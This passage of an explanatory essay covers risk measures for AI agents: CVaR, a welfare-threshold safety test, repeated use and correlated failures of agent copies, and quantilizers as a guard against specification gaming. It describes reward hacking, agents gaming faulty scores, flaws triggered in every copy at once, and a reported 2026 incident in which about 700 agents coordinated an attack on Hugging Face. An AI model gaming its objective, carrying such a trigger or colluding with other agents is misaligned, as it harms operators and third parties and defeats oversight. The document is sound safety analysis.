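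The advantage also disappears after the draw. In the month when the draw selects the operation, having it is worth 424.7 to the patient, while waiting and drawing again next month is worth about 427.6. If she reconsiders at that point, she will put the operation off. If she does so every time, she ends up waiting forever, which is worth 424.0, less than operating at once. Measuring risk at each step keeps her plans consistent from one month to the next, but it doesn't stop her from changing her mind between the draw and the action within a month.

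The paper proves that if the agent instead minimizes CVaR at each step, some deterministic policy is always at least as good as the best randomized one. Like the argument for a single decision, the proof uses the formula for CVaR as a minimum over thresholds. A designer using this objective can therefore ignore randomized policies, provided the agent has no other limits to meet.

### A threshold that every action must pass

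The strictest standard bans unsafe actions, so it needs a test for identifying them. In *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024) propose one for agents that make social decisions such as setting tax rates. They measure how well off a society is by combining the welfare of its members, then add up this measure over future steps, giving later steps less weight. Most of the paper concerns "probably approximately aligned" policies, which with high probability come close to the best achievable total. Because these policies require a very accurate model of the world, Berdoz and Wattenhofer also define a weaker standard, which they call safety.

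A policy is safe if, in any state, every action a that it might draw satisfies

E[W*(s′)] ≥ ω,

where s′ is the state that follows the action, W* is the future welfare that the best possible policy could achieve from there, and ω is a threshold. The condition has to hold with probability at least 1 − δ, for some small δ.

This standard separates Gamble from Sampler, which no law-invariant measure can do. If the results in the running example are counted as welfare and the threshold is 5, Gamble's command passes with an expected value of 8.99, while Sampler's deletion command fails at minus 1,000. The standard is in effect an interim evaluation turned into a rule. But because it uses expected welfare rather than the worst case, it doesn't protect against Gamble's hidden fault.

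The definition also requires only that each action leave a good enough course open to the society, not that the agent follow it. Berdoz and Wattenhofer's short summary of their work may make the requirement seem stronger, because it describes a safe policy as one whose every action keeps welfare above the threshold. An agent that put off an essential repair every day, while keeping the repair possible, would meet the requirement every day without ever making the repair.

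To apply the test, the agent needs estimates of how much welfare can follow each action. It gets them by simulating possible futures with a model of the world and asking a sample of people how they would rate the results. Berdoz and Wattenhofer then allow an action only if its estimated value is at least

γω + U_max + α.

The discount factor γ, a number below 1, sets how much less each later step counts. U_max is the highest welfare possible in a single step. The estimated value includes the welfare of the next step, so the rule raises the threshold by U_max to ensure that high welfare in that step can't offset very low welfare later. The last term, α, is a safety margin for errors in the estimates.

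The guarantee holds even if the agent runs few simulations and asks few people, because the margin grows to compensate. Poor estimates then make the agent less useful, not less safe. More simulations and more answers shrink most of the margin, but not the part that comes from errors in the model of the world. That part is

2·ΔU·d′ / (1 − γ)²,

where ΔU is the range of welfare in one step and d′ limits how far the model's probability for any event can be from the true one. Suppose welfare in a step lies between 0 and 1, and the model's probabilities are within one percentage point of the truth, so that d′ is 0.01. If γ is 0.9, future welfare can add up to at most 10, and this part of the margin is 2. If γ is 0.99, future welfare can reach 100, but the margin is 200, so no action can ever pass. Berdoz and Wattenhofer acknowledge that an inaccurate model will eventually make the agent refuse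 to do anything. They also concede that nobody can measure the model's error exactly without knowing how the world really works, so in practice the margin rests on a cautious guess. One percentage point is a demanding target for a model of society, yet it is ten times the probability of Gamble's disaster.

A randomized policy meets the standard only if unsafe actions have a probability of exactly zero. Sampler fails despite the δ in the definition, because δ allows for errors in the estimates, not for rare draws. Cutting the probability of the deletion command from 0.001 to one in a billion would make Sampler far less dangerous, but it would still fail. Agents built on language models will usually fail too, because these models give almost every possible output a nonzero probability.

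Berdoz and Wattenhofer therefore remove the unsafe actions before the agent draws one, and rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. For Sampler, this leaves only the harmless command, with a probability of 0.999/0.999 = 1 and a value of 10. (Their formula divides by one minus the total probability of the allowed actions, apparently by mistake, since that would give the harmless command a probability of 999.) The agent could instead draw first and redraw after each rejection, but this gives the same probabilities only if the test always gives the same result for the same action, which a test based on random simulations may not do.

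If every action fails the test, the agent stops. Berdoz and Wattenhofer argue that society is probably not in a destructive state then, because the agent's earlier actions all passed. But the earlier tests show only that a good course of action was available, and doing nothing may not have been one. For example, an agent that stops halfway through moving a database to a new server may leave the company with no working copy.

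The test can also make mistakes, and δ limits their probability only for one decision at a time. If δ is 0.001, the probability that the test wrongly clears at least one action in a run of 100 decisions could be as high as about 10%. A company that wants to keep this probability at 0.001 for the whole run would have to set δ at 0.00001. As δ shrinks, the part of the margin that depends on it grows only with the square root of a logarithm, so the stricter setting restricts the agent relatively little.

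## Does the verdict change when the same policy is used many times?

The verdict often changes with repeated use, and it can change in either direction. If the uses are independent and their losses add up, a policy with a good average becomes almost certain to do well in total as the number of uses grows. Repetition gives no such assurance if a single catastrophe ends everything or if many copies of an agent fail together. A company that releases an agent decides how the agent will behave in thousands of separate cases, so the company may have reason to judge a policy differently from a customer who will use the agent once.

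### Whose choice is it?

Thoma calls this the moral proxy problem. An artificial agent makes decisions on someone's behalf, but it is often unclear whose. It could be acting for the individual user, who may face a given dangerous choice once in a lifetime, or for the designer or a regulator, who decides how every copy of the agent handles that choice.

In one of Thoma's cases, the software running a rescue centre has to send its only team to one of two accidents. The team would certainly save one person at the first accident. At the second, it would have a 50% chance of saving three people and would otherwise save nobody. The expected number of people saved is higher at the second accident, 1.5 rather than 1, but Thoma thinks a human coordinator could reasonably prefer the certain rescue. For readers who disagree, she lowers the 50% chance to 34%, which makes the expected numbers almost equal,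 at 1.02 and 1.

Suppose a designer has to settle 100 independent choices like the original one, all in the same way. Always going to the first accident saves 100 people for certain. Always going to the second saves 150 on average, and Thoma puts the chance of saving fewer than 100 at less than 0.5% (it is about 0.04%). Insisting on the certain rescue now seems far too cautious.

In her other case, a self-driving car approaches a person stumbling at the roadside. If the car stays in its lane, it has a 0.3% chance of killing that person. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1% chance of colliding with a car coming up from behind and killing the two people inside. Changing lanes has fewer expected deaths, but Thoma points out that a driver who gives extra weight to the worst outcome may refuse to risk killing two people. Over 100,000 such moments, staying in the lane kills 300 people on average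 and changing lanes kills 200. The chance that changing lanes kills more people is only about one in 10,000.

Thoma concludes that an agent acting for its user should sometimes be risk-averse, while an agent acting for its designer should maximize expected value in each choice. These conclusions are consistent because the user and the designer face different decisions. She doesn't say which should prevail. Reasonable people disagree about risk, which is a reason to let users adjust their own agent's caution, or to give the agent the most cautious of the reasonable attitudes if the designer doesn't know the user's. But the designer would then knowingly release agents that will almost certainly save fewer people. Sharing responsibility doesn't help much, since each party would have to answer for a choice that makes sense only from the other's position.

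The verdict depends heavily on who bears the risk. A firm that wants an agent to be careful with the firm's own database has a strong claim to such an agent. The driver's claim is weaker, because the people who might die are strangers who never agreed to his attitude to risk. If they don't know which of them will be in danger, each is safer with the policy that kills fewer people.

### A thousand uses of Gamble

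Over 1,000 uses, Safe earns 5,000. If Gamble destroys k databases, it earns

10 × (1,000 − k) − 1,000k = 10,000 − 1,010k,

which is more than 5,000 as long as k is at most 4. Gamble destroys one database on average. If the uses are independent, the probability that it destroys four or fewer, and so beats Safe, is about 99.6%.

This can persuade even a cautious designer. A single use of Gamble loses 91 on average in the worst 1% of cases, so by CVaR at that level it is much riskier than Safe. Over 1,000 independent uses, however, the worst 1% of totals still average a gain of about 5,520, which is better than Safe. A user who faces one use and a designer who faces 1,000 can therefore choose differently even if they are equally cautious by this measure.

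But the 99.6% is not a sufficient argument by itself. Suppose the hidden fault affects only one database in a million but causes a loss of 6 million. Gamble is then worth about 4 per use, which is less than Safe, yet it beats Safe over 1,000 uses with probability 99.9%. This is because almost every set of 1,000 uses contains no disaster, but in the rare set that does, the loss far exceeds all the gains. Thoma's designer has a stronger argument because the policy she prefers has the better average and is also more likely to come out ahead.

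An option with a higher average can also take a very long time to reliably produce a higher total. In the version of the rescue case with a 34% chance, going to the second accident 100 times saves fewer than 100 people about 46% of the time. The chance of saving fewer than one person per rescue on average drops below 1% only after about 27,000 rescues. Wilkinson's *Can risk aversion survive the long run?* compares curing one person of blindness for certain with a 1% chance of curing 101. After 10,000 such choices, the riskier option still has about a 49% chance of curing fewer people. A reliable advantage takes longer to emerge when the events are rare, because the total depends on how many of them happen to occur.

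### When one catastrophe ends everything

The 99.6% allows for as many as four catastrophes, but a firm that loses its only database may not survive the first. If each use has a probability p of catastrophe and the uses are independent, all n of them go well with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability of at least one catastrophe is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Uses of Gamble | Probability of at least one catastrophe |
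|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% |

So over the same 1,000 uses, Gamble has a 99.6% chance of beating Safe and a 63% chance of causing at least one catastrophe. Both figures are correct, but the 99.6% assumes that the agent carries on after a catastrophe and that later gains can make up for it. The 63% is also the chance that this assumption matters, since it matters only if a catastrophe occurs. If a catastrophe ends everything, Gamble has a 63% chance of ending everything within those 1,000 uses.

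Which figure matters depends on whether the uses put the same thing at risk. When 1,000 firms each use Gamble once, the other 999 can carry on if one is ruined, so the designer can add up the losses. But a firm that uses Gamble 1,000 times on a database it can't replace will more likely than not be ruined.

Expected value can account for a terminal loss, but only if the designer applies it to the whole sequence of uses. Suppose a catastrophe subtracts 1,000 from the total and also prevents all later uses. Using Gamble up to 1,000 times is then worth about 5,680, compared with 5,000 for Safe. If more than about 1,300 uses are planned, Safe is better. Gamble can't earn more than 8,990 on average, however long the plan is, because a catastrophe eventually ends it, while Safe keeps earning 5 per use.

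Using Safe first and Gamble later does better than using either policy throughout. Gamble earns 3.99 more than Safe on each use, but each use carries a 0.001 risk of losing everything the firm still expects to earn. Gamble is therefore worth using only when the remaining uses are worth less than 3,990. For 1,000 uses, the best plan is to use Safe for the first 413 and Gamble for the last 587. This plan is worth about 6,060.

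A designer who follows this plan is risk-neutral about the total, but she appears risk-averse for the first 413 uses because she turns down the option with the higher immediate payoff. To move from the total to the single choice, Thoma explicitly assumes that no choice affects the others. This holds in her examples of rescues and lane changes, but not when a loss is terminal.

### Samuelson's colleague

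In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), the economist Paul Samuelson describes offering some lunch companions a bet on a coin toss that would win them $200 or lose them $100. One colleague refused because he would feel the loss more than the gain, but said he would accept 100 such bets. He would then be almost sure to come out ahead.

Samuelson argued that this was a mistake for anyone who maximizes expected utility. Suppose the colleague has agreed to 100 bets and has finished 99 of them. If he would refuse a single bet however much he had won or lost by then, he would rather skip the last one, so he would prefer 99 bets to 100. By the same reasoning, he would prefer 98 to 99, and so on down to none, so he should refuse the whole series. The near certainty of winning overall doesn't change this, because the unlikely losses grow with the number of bets, up to $10,000 for 100 bets.

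The proof relies on the demanding assumption that the colleague would refuse the bet at every level of wealth he might reach along the way. For example, a person whose utility is the square root of her wealth refuses the bet when she has $100 but accepts it once she has more than $112.50. Samuelson himself warned that someone who would take single bets when richer may find a long sequence acceptable, provided that losses are not infinitely bad when she is poorer. *Adding Risks* (Ross, 1999) goes further and describes accepting long sequences of good bets as both consistent with expected utility and "quite usual".

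Thoma defends the colleague in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run* (2019), even if he would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth. Expected utility theory can explain such a refusal only if a dollar is worth at most 0.2% as much to him when he is $2,000 richer as when he is $100 poorer. Hardly anyone values money like that, so she thinks the theory is at fault. Buchak's rule fits the colleague better. With r(p) = p² and utility equal to money, one bet is worth −$25 and two are still not worth taking, but three are, and 100 are worth more than $4,000.

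Thoma then uses this result to object to Buchak's rule. Most people face small risks throughout their lives. If they choose the best plan for the whole series and stick to it, they should accept nearly every favourable risk under Buchak's rule, so the rule no longer supports the everyday caution it was meant to explain.

Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, uses a similar argument to defend maximizing expected value in moral choices. He argues that over a long enough series of decisions, all but extraordinarily risk-averse people would prefer always to choose the option with the higher expected value. An extraordinarily risk-averse person, in his sense, would for example rather lose $5 for certain than run a one-in-1,000 risk of losing $10. The decisions must be independent, though not necessarily identical, and no single decision may have stakes that far outweigh the rest.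 He also sets aside options that break moral rules against imposing risks of harm on others.

Those exclusions cover much of what worries people about AI agents, since a catastrophe may well outweigh all the other outcomes and usually harms someone who didn't choose the risk. Wilkinson, who thinks these arguments don't defeat risk aversion, also lists decisions with particularly high stakes among the exceptions. He adds decisions near the end of a life, when too few other decisions remain to even out the results.

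Samuelson also made a point relevant to the designer. He thought his colleague really wanted to divide a risk rather than add more risks. A hundred bets that each win $2 or lose $1 would have divided the risk for him. Similarly, an insurance company reduces each owner's risk by sharing the same ships among more owners, not by insuring more ships.

Selling Gamble to 1,000 firms does not reduce any one firm's 0.001 risk of disaster. The 99.6% chance of beating Safe applies to each firm only if the firms share the results equally. Without sharing or some form of compensation, the designer is relying on an average result that no firm gets.

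### Probabilities too small to count

Zhao mentions the philosophers Bostrom and Monton, who have argued for treating extremely low probabilities as zero. This approach is attractive because it prevents a tiny chance of an enormous benefit from outweighing a modest but certain one.

Ignoring small probabilities of harm is dangerous if an agent judges each use of a policy separately. Suppose a company ignores any risk below 1%. It then ignores Gamble's 0.1% risk of catastrophe, treats every use as a certain gain of 10, and chooses Gamble 1,000 times. The risk of at least one catastrophe passes 1% at the eleventh use and reaches 63% by the last. The company would make the same choices if a catastrophe meant losing a billion, because it ignores the size of any loss with a probability below 1%.

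A lower threshold only delays the point at which a catastrophe becomes likely. If a company ignores risks below one in a million per use, an agent with a one-in-two-million risk passes every time. After ten million uses, the chance of at least one catastrophe is more than 99%.

The company could apply the threshold to all the uses together, but then it has to decide which uses to count together. If it counts each customer, month or software version separately, it could find that every group falls below the threshold. Such a threshold is a poor guide to whether the agent is safe, because regrouping the same uses can change the verdict.

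It is better to divide one overall limit among the uses, as with the steps of a single run. A 1% limit for 1,000 uses allows 0.001% per use. This works whether or not the uses are independent, since the probability of at least one catastrophe is never greater than the sum of the probabilities for each use. Showing that an agent meets such a low limit is a separate difficulty. An evaluator who uses expected value needs no threshold, because she counts the risk of catastrophe in every use.

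### Copies that fail together

The reassuring figures for many uses all depend on the outcomes being independent. Zhao notes that if a single coin toss settles all 100 bets, the colleague either wins $20,000 or loses $10,000. Anyone who refuses one bet should refuse this as well.

Copies of an AI model share the same training and therefore the same flaws, so their failures are less independent than separate coin tosses. Suppose Gamble's 0.001 risk is entirely the chance that the model has a flaw that makes every copy delete its database. The chance of any deletion in 1,000 uses is then 0.1%, instead of the 63% it would be if the copies failed independently, but if it happens, all 1,000 databases are lost. The expected total is still 8,990, and the 1,000 uses amount to one use of Gamble with every outcome 1,000 times as large.

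Even a slight doubt about a shared flaw can cancel the benefit of repetition. Suppose the designer is 99% sure that Gamble fails once in 1,000 uses and thinks there is a 1% chance that it fails once in ten. Over 1,000 uses, the worst 1% of cases are now those with the higher failure rate, and they lose 91,000 on average. That is 91 per use, the same CVaR as a single use of the original Gamble. Even if the uses are independent given the failure rate, an error in the designer's estimate of that rate affects every copy.

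Agents can also influence one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents used a shared message board to coordinate an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Testing an agent alone may therefore understate how often it misbehaves in a group.

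Randomizing can make copies act less alike. In the earlier example, exactly one of 1,000 look-alike commands deletes everything. Suppose that 1,000 firms each need to run one command, and that the harmful one is the same everywhere.

| Plan | Chance that any database is lost | Average number lost | Most that can be lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every agent runs the seventeenth command | 0.1% | 1 | 1,000 |
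| Every agent makes its own random draw | 63% | 1 | 1,000, but rarely more than 4 |
| Every agent runs a different command from a list | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| One agent tries the seventeenth command before the others run anything | 0.1% | 0.001 | 1 |

The first three plans have the same expected total, 8,990. Losing many databases is far less likely with separate draws than if every agent runs the seventeenth command, so a designer who fears a mass failure has a reason to randomize. The draws must be independent, though, because copies that share a random seed may all pick the same command. A fixed list limits the damage even more reliably, but it guarantees that one firm will lose its data.

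The trial is better than all three. If the seventeenth command works, the other agents can run it too, and if it deletes the database, they can run any other command. The expected total rises to about 9,999. The trial works so well because the copies are alike, so the designer can learn from one result what would happen to all of them.

A flaw may not appear on the first use. If it destroys one database in ten, a trial with 30 firms has about a 96% chance of revealing it, but about three databases would be lost. A trial does not protect against a flaw that has no effect until a particular date or a widely shared message triggers it in every copy at once.

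## Can drawing from trusted behaviour keep the chance of catastrophe low?

Drawing from trusted behaviour can keep the chance of catastrophe low if that behaviour is very rarely catastrophic and the agent improves on it only modestly. An agent that imitates careful people runs roughly the risks they run. An agent that searches for the highest-scoring action may do far worse, since leaving harm out of the score can make a harmful action score well. A quantilizer is a compromise that draws at random from the best-scoring part of what the people do, which limits how much more dangerous it can be than they are.

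### How a quantilizer chooses

Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduced quantilizers in a 2016 workshop paper. MIRI's announcement of the paper, *New paper*, illustrates the problem using a program that has to make money on the stock market and whose goal does not account for market crashes.

To choose an action, a quantilizer

1. takes a base distribution, which is a trusted distribution of actions, such as how often human engineers run each command
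2. ranks the actions by their estimated value
3. keeps the best-scoring actions that together make up a fraction q of the base distribution
4. draws one of them, in proportion to its base probability.

Suppose a company's engineers use 1,000 different commands equally often to tidy databases, one of which deletes everything. The base distribution has a catastrophe probability of 0.001, the same as Sampler's. With q = 0.1, the agent keeps the 100 commands with the highest scores and runs one of them at random. With q = 1, it imitates the engineers. As q approaches zero, it becomes an ordinary optimizer limited to commands the engineers sometimes use.

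The safety guarantee comes from the last step. To make the probabilities of the kept actions add up to 1, the agent divides each base probability by q. (An action that straddles the cutoff gets a little less.) Write D(a) for the base probability of action a and Q(a) for its probability under the quantilizer. Then for every action,

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

Now let h(a) be the harm that each action does, which may be zero but not negative. Multiplying both sides by h(a) and adding up over all actions gives

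expected harm under Q ≤ (expected harm under D)/q.

The inequality holds for every possible h, so nobody needs to know what h is. If a catastrophe again counts as a harm of 1 and everything else as 0, a base probability of 0.001 gives a bound of 0.01 at q = 0.1 and 0.1 at q = 0.01. At q = 0.001 the bound is 1, which any probability satisfies. The agent then always runs the single top-scoring command, which may be the one that deletes everything.

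The bound describes the worst case, in which the agent keeps the harmful command. If the score is unrelated to harm, the harmful command has only a one in ten chance of being in the top tenth, and the overall probability of catastrophe stays at 0.001. Quantilizing raises the risk only to the extent that harmful commands tend to score higher, which they often do because skipping precautions saves time.

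To see what the agent gains in return, suppose that the commands' estimated values are spread evenly between 0 and 20, and that the harmful command costs 1,000 more than its score suggests. The engineers then lose 1 on average to this hidden cost, and a quantilizer loses at most 1/q. The best-scoring fraction q of commands has an average score of 20 − 10q, so the agent is sure of an expected value of at least

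20 − 10q − 1/q.

| q | Catastrophe probability, at most | Average score | Expected value, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0.001 | 10 | 9 |
| 0.3 | 0.0033 | 17 | 13.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 19 | 9 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 19.9 | −80 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 20 | −980 |

The best q is about 0.32. Below that, the agent loses more in safety than it gains in score, and at q = 0.1 its guarantee is no better than that of plain imitation. Below about 0.07, its guarantee is worse than the 5 that Safe provides for certain. A modest amount of selection achieves most of the possible gain in score because the top third of the commands scores nearly as well as the very best.

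### Why draw an action instead of picking one?

Always running, say, the fiftieth-best command is less safe than drawing at random from the top 100, though it looks just as moderate. If the fiftieth command is the harmful one, the agent deletes the database every time. The engineers run that command once in 1,000 times, so the fixed choice makes it 1,000 times as likely, while drawing from the top 100 makes it only 10 times as likely. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to taking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple, which is safe enough even if nobody can vouch for any particular apple.

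As with the 1,000 look-alike commands, the case for drawing depends on the worst-case rule, because under equal odds a fixed choice would be just as good. A designer who knows how the errors in her scores are distributed doesn't need to draw, because she can work out which rank has the highest expected value after accounting for them and always run the command at that rank. But she would need to know a lot about rare, large errors, and a small mistake about them could shift the best rank a long way.

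If it isn't known which actions are harmful, no other policy with the same guarantee has a higher average score than a quantilizer. Suppose a policy is guaranteed to multiply expected harm by at most 1/q, whichever actions turn out to be harmful. Then it can't make any single action more than 1/q times as likely as it is in the base distribution, because all the harm might lie in that action. The highest average score within these limits comes from giving the best action as much probability as the limit allows, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1, which is what a quantilizer does.

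The same argument applies to discarding the very top of the ranking as well, on the grounds that the most extreme actions are the most suspicious. This makes sense only if the designer has some reason to think that harm is concentrated there. If the agent draws from between the 90th and 99th percentiles, each remaining action becomes about 11 times as likely as under the trusted behaviour, instead of 10 times, and the average score falls.

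In best-of-n sampling, a related method already common with language models, the model writes n answers and the software keeps the one that scores highest. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the resulting probability density, in which an answer's original probability is multiplied by n·uⁿ⁻¹, where u is its rank on a scale from 0 to 1. This factor is never more than n, so best-of-10 has the same bound as a quantilizer with q = 0.1. Its answers rank slightly lower, at the 91st percentile on average compared with the quantilizer's 95th, but it needs only ten samples and the designer doesn't have to work out where the top tenth begins.

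### Three steps at once or one at a time

The bound covers a single draw. If the agent quantilizes again at every step, the factors can multiply. Suppose an agent is moving a database to a new server in three steps, with ten options at each step that engineers use equally often. The highest-scoring options are, in order, deleting the old backups, switching off the live copy, and rewriting the data in place. Each is harmless alone, but together they destroy the data. The engineers choose all three in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 of their runs.

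An agent that quantilizes each step separately at q = 0.1 keeps only the top option each time, so it is certain to destroy the data. This makes the harmful sequence 1,000 times as likely, although no single choice becomes more than 10 times as likely. If the agent instead ranks all 1,000 possible plans by total score and draws from the best 100, the harmful plan has a probability of 0.01.

Quantilizing whole plans is safer but gives up some performance. If the options at each step score from 1 to 10, the whole-plan quantilizer averages a total of about 25, compared with 30 for separate steps and 16.5 for imitation. An agent could also quantilize each step separately and hold the overall factor at 10, but it would have to keep the top 46% of options at each of the three steps. Over a long run, holding the factor at 10 would let it discard almost no options at each step. An agent that discards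 only the worst tenth of its options at each of 500 steps can make a harmful sequence more than 10²² times as likely.

Quantilizing over whole plans makes the method safe but also hard to use. The agent has to compare complete plans before it starts, including how it would respond to what it finds along the way, and the designer needs a trusted distribution of entire runs. The limit on the chance of catastrophe also applies only to each run separately. If that chance is at its limit of 0.01 per run, the chance of at least one catastrophe in 100 independent runs is 63%.

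Separate draws are acceptable if the harm at each step doesn't depend on the other steps. Suppose the engineers have a 0.001 probability of losing a different database at each of three steps. They then lose 0.003 databases per run on average, and an agent that quantilizes each step at q = 0.1 loses at most 0.03 on average. The agent's expected loss is again at most 10 times the engineers', because the total harm is the sum of the harms at each step and doesn't depend on a combination of actions.

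Vanessa Kosoy turned this idea into a method for Markov decision processes in 2018. Her version replaces the base distribution with a trusted policy and assumes that each state carries some unknown penalty, which is never negative. The only thing known about the penalties is that the trusted policy incurs no more than η on average. The agent then looks for the policy with the best guaranteed result, which is

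expected reward − η × (largest ratio of time spent in any state to the time the trusted policy spends there).

Later steps are discounted here. In the one-step example with 1,000 commands, η is 1 and the largest ratio is 1/q, so the formula gives the same trade-off as before. An agent that follows the formula never enters a state that the trusted policy never enters, because the ratio would be infinite.

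Kosoy proves that a computer can find the best policy efficiently and that, if the discount is the same at each step, the policy needs to depend only on the current state. The best policy in her setting may have to randomize, whereas an ordinary Markov decision process always has a best policy that is deterministic.

The method assumes that total harm is a sum of penalties for individual states. Whether this is reasonable depends on what the states record. If they record that the backups are gone and the live copy is off, the method can penalize rewriting the data in that situation, and the agent will avoid making such a rewrite much more likely. If they record only which step the agent has reached, the model doesn't represent the dangerous combination, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

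### When does quantilizing beat imitating and optimizing?

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, splits the real value of an action into the score that the designer wrote down and a hidden part, which can be harmful or beneficial. The designer knows only that the hidden part lowers the value of the human demonstrators' actions by no more than k on average. Carey finds that the way of choosing actions with the best guaranteed performance depends on how large the hidden harms and benefits can be.

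| Hidden harm | Hidden benefit | Best guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | Limited | Quantilizing, with a suitable q |
| Limited | Unlimited | Optimizing or imitating |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | Imitating |

Unlimited hidden benefits can mask hidden harm. Suppose half of the engineers' commands make a backup, which has a hidden benefit of 500, and the other half are faster but skip the backup, which does hidden harm of 500. These hidden effects average zero, so the engineers' behaviour looks safe. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 runs only the faster commands, so it does hidden harm of 500 every time, with no backups to offset it. MIRI similarly warns that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to be either very good or very bad.

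If hidden harm is limited, an optimizer guarantees at least the top score minus the largest possible harm. A quantilizer can suffer that same harm on every action it keeps, while benefits in the actions it discards make the average look acceptable. Since its score is lower, its guarantee is worse than the optimizer's.

The bound on the probability of a catastrophe holds in all of these cases because it doesn't offset disasters with benefits. In the backup example, the expected harm before subtracting benefits is 250 for the engineers and 500 for the quantilizer, exactly the permitted factor of 2. Carey's conditions matter for whether quantilizing is worthwhile overall. They seem fairly plausible for an agent that tidies databases, since an action can be much worse than it looks but not much better.

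Carey also tested quantilizers in three video-game-like tasks, each with a score that differed from the real aim:

- In Mountain Car, a car has to get out of a valley quickly, but the score rewards it for being far to the right.
- In Hopper, a one-legged robot has to stay up and move forward, but the score rewards it for leaning forward.
- In Video Pinball, the score is the game's own, but the designer objects to a trick that traps the ball between two bumpers and collects points indefinitely.

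The quantilizers learned by imitating only the top-scoring fraction q of human runs, with q ranging from 0.5 down to 0.01. Carey compared them with an agent that imitated all the runs and one that optimized the score. The optimizer exploited the faulty score in all three tasks and did badly at the real aim. The quantilizers did better than the optimizer in each task.

The quantilizers did less well against plain imitation. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 was substantially better than the imitator, and those with larger q did about as well as the imitator. In the other two tasks, the quantilizers were somewhat worse. One of these, Video Pinball, was the only task that met the conditions for the guarantee, so quantilizing should have done best there. According to the paper's abstract, quantilizing outperforms the baselines, which is true of the optimizer but not of the imitator.

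A shortage of data may explain part of this. Carey had 3,835 human runs of Hopper, 901 of Mountain Car and 380 of Video Pinball. The top 1% of these is about 38, 9 and 4 runs, and four is very few for a network to learn pinball from. The guarantee applies to a quantilizer that draws from the true base distribution, and these agents only approximated such a quantilizer. The difference matters more when the danger is a rare catastrophe, because a network that imitates people imperfectly may sometimes do things that none of them would. None of the three tasks included such a catastrophe, so the experiments provide evidence about faulty scores but not about the guarantee.

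### Objections

Many people's main doubt about quantilizers is where the trusted distribution would come from. Records of human work are the obvious source, but they don't cover new situations directly, so the agent needs a model that predicts what people would do. If the engineers cause a catastrophe once in 1,000 times and the model of them does so once in 100, the bound on the chance of catastrophe at q = 0.1 is 0.1 instead of 0.01. Actions can also become more dangerous when an agent takes them. An engineer who starts a risky command may watch its progress and stop it, but an agent that copies only the command lacks that safeguard. Recording and imitating whole procedures would fix this, but it requires more data.

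The base distribution also limits what the agent can achieve. Suppose a brilliant solution to some problem has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring to a human. To choose it even half the time, an agent must make it 500,000 times as likely, and a guarantee loose enough to allow that also allows disasters to become 500,000 times as likely. The designer could accept this if catastrophes had a probability far below one in a million under the base distribution, but she is unlikely to have such a distribution for a task that people can't already do. Quantilizing suits tasks where being somewhat better than a good human is enough. The LessWrong wiki entry *Quantilization* describes the design as more a theoretical tool than something to build.

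A limit on the probability of catastrophe sets the minimum value of q. If the probability of catastrophe under the base distribution is 0.001 and the company tolerates 0.005, then q must be at least 0.001/0.005 = 0.2. If the company tolerates less than 0.001, no value of q is enough, because q can't exceed 1. Quantilizing limits how much worse an agent can be than its base distribution, but it can't guarantee that the agent is safer.

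The calculation is sensitive to errors in the base probability. In the earlier table, the best q was about 0.32. If the engineers' true catastrophe probability is 0.01 instead of 0.001, the guaranteed value at that q is about −15, while imitation is worth 0. The mistake lowers the quantilizer's guaranteed value three times as much as it lowers the imitator's value, because the quantilizer multiplies every unnoticed risk by 1/q. A cautious designer will therefore choose a larger q than her best estimate suggests.

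If harmful actions really make up only 0.001 of the base distribution, they can fill at most 1% of the top-scoring tenth, which is what an agent with q = 0.1 samples from. More common harms can fill all of it. Suppose a tenth of the engineers' commands quietly weaken the database's security and are also the fastest. An agent with q = 0.1 will then run only those commands, which is consistent with the bound of 0.1/0.1 = 1. A larger q would help a little, but random sampling can't fix the main problem, which is that the score rewards the harm.

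*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) reaches a similar conclusion about agents whose reward signal is wrong in some states. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and gives it the maximum reward. The paper shows that an agent based on quantilizing can cope better with such errors than an optimizer if states with high rewards are much more numerous than corrupt ones. Suppose 100 states have a true reward of at least 0.9, and another 10 show a reward of 1 but have a true reward of 0. An optimizer may settle in one of the 10. An agent that picks at random among all 110 has a 9% chance of choosing a worthless state, and its average true reward is at least about 0.82. With 10 good states and 100 worthless ones, that chance would rise to 91%.

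Finally, a quantilizer might hand its task to something more dangerous, since writing a program that optimizes the score without restraint is an effective way to get a high score. MIRI replies that people rarely do this, so the base distribution makes it unlikely. Whether it is unlikely enough depends on how rarely people do it. If engineers would launch such a program in one run out of 1,000, the agent might do so in one out of 100. *Embedded Agency* adds that if a quantilizer builds a successor, the successor doesn't seem likely to be a quantilizer too.

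### Several models, none of them fully trusted

A quantilizer depends on one distribution that the designer trusts. She may instead have several AI models and believe that most of them are safe, without knowing which. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) propose a method for this situation in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*. They are particularly concerned with harms that nobody can detect by looking at the output, such as a well-hidden security flaw in a long program, so the kind of check that rescued Sampler would not work.

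The method uses k models, of which the designer assumes that at least s are safe. It works in rounds. In each round, the software picks a model at random, has it produce an output, and looks up how likely each of the k models was to produce the same output. It then accepts the output with probability

(average of the s smallest of these probabilities) / (average of all k).

The software almost certainly accepts an output if all the models assign it about the same probability, and almost certainly rejects one that only a single model would ever produce. If it has accepted no output after R rounds, it abstains and returns nothing.

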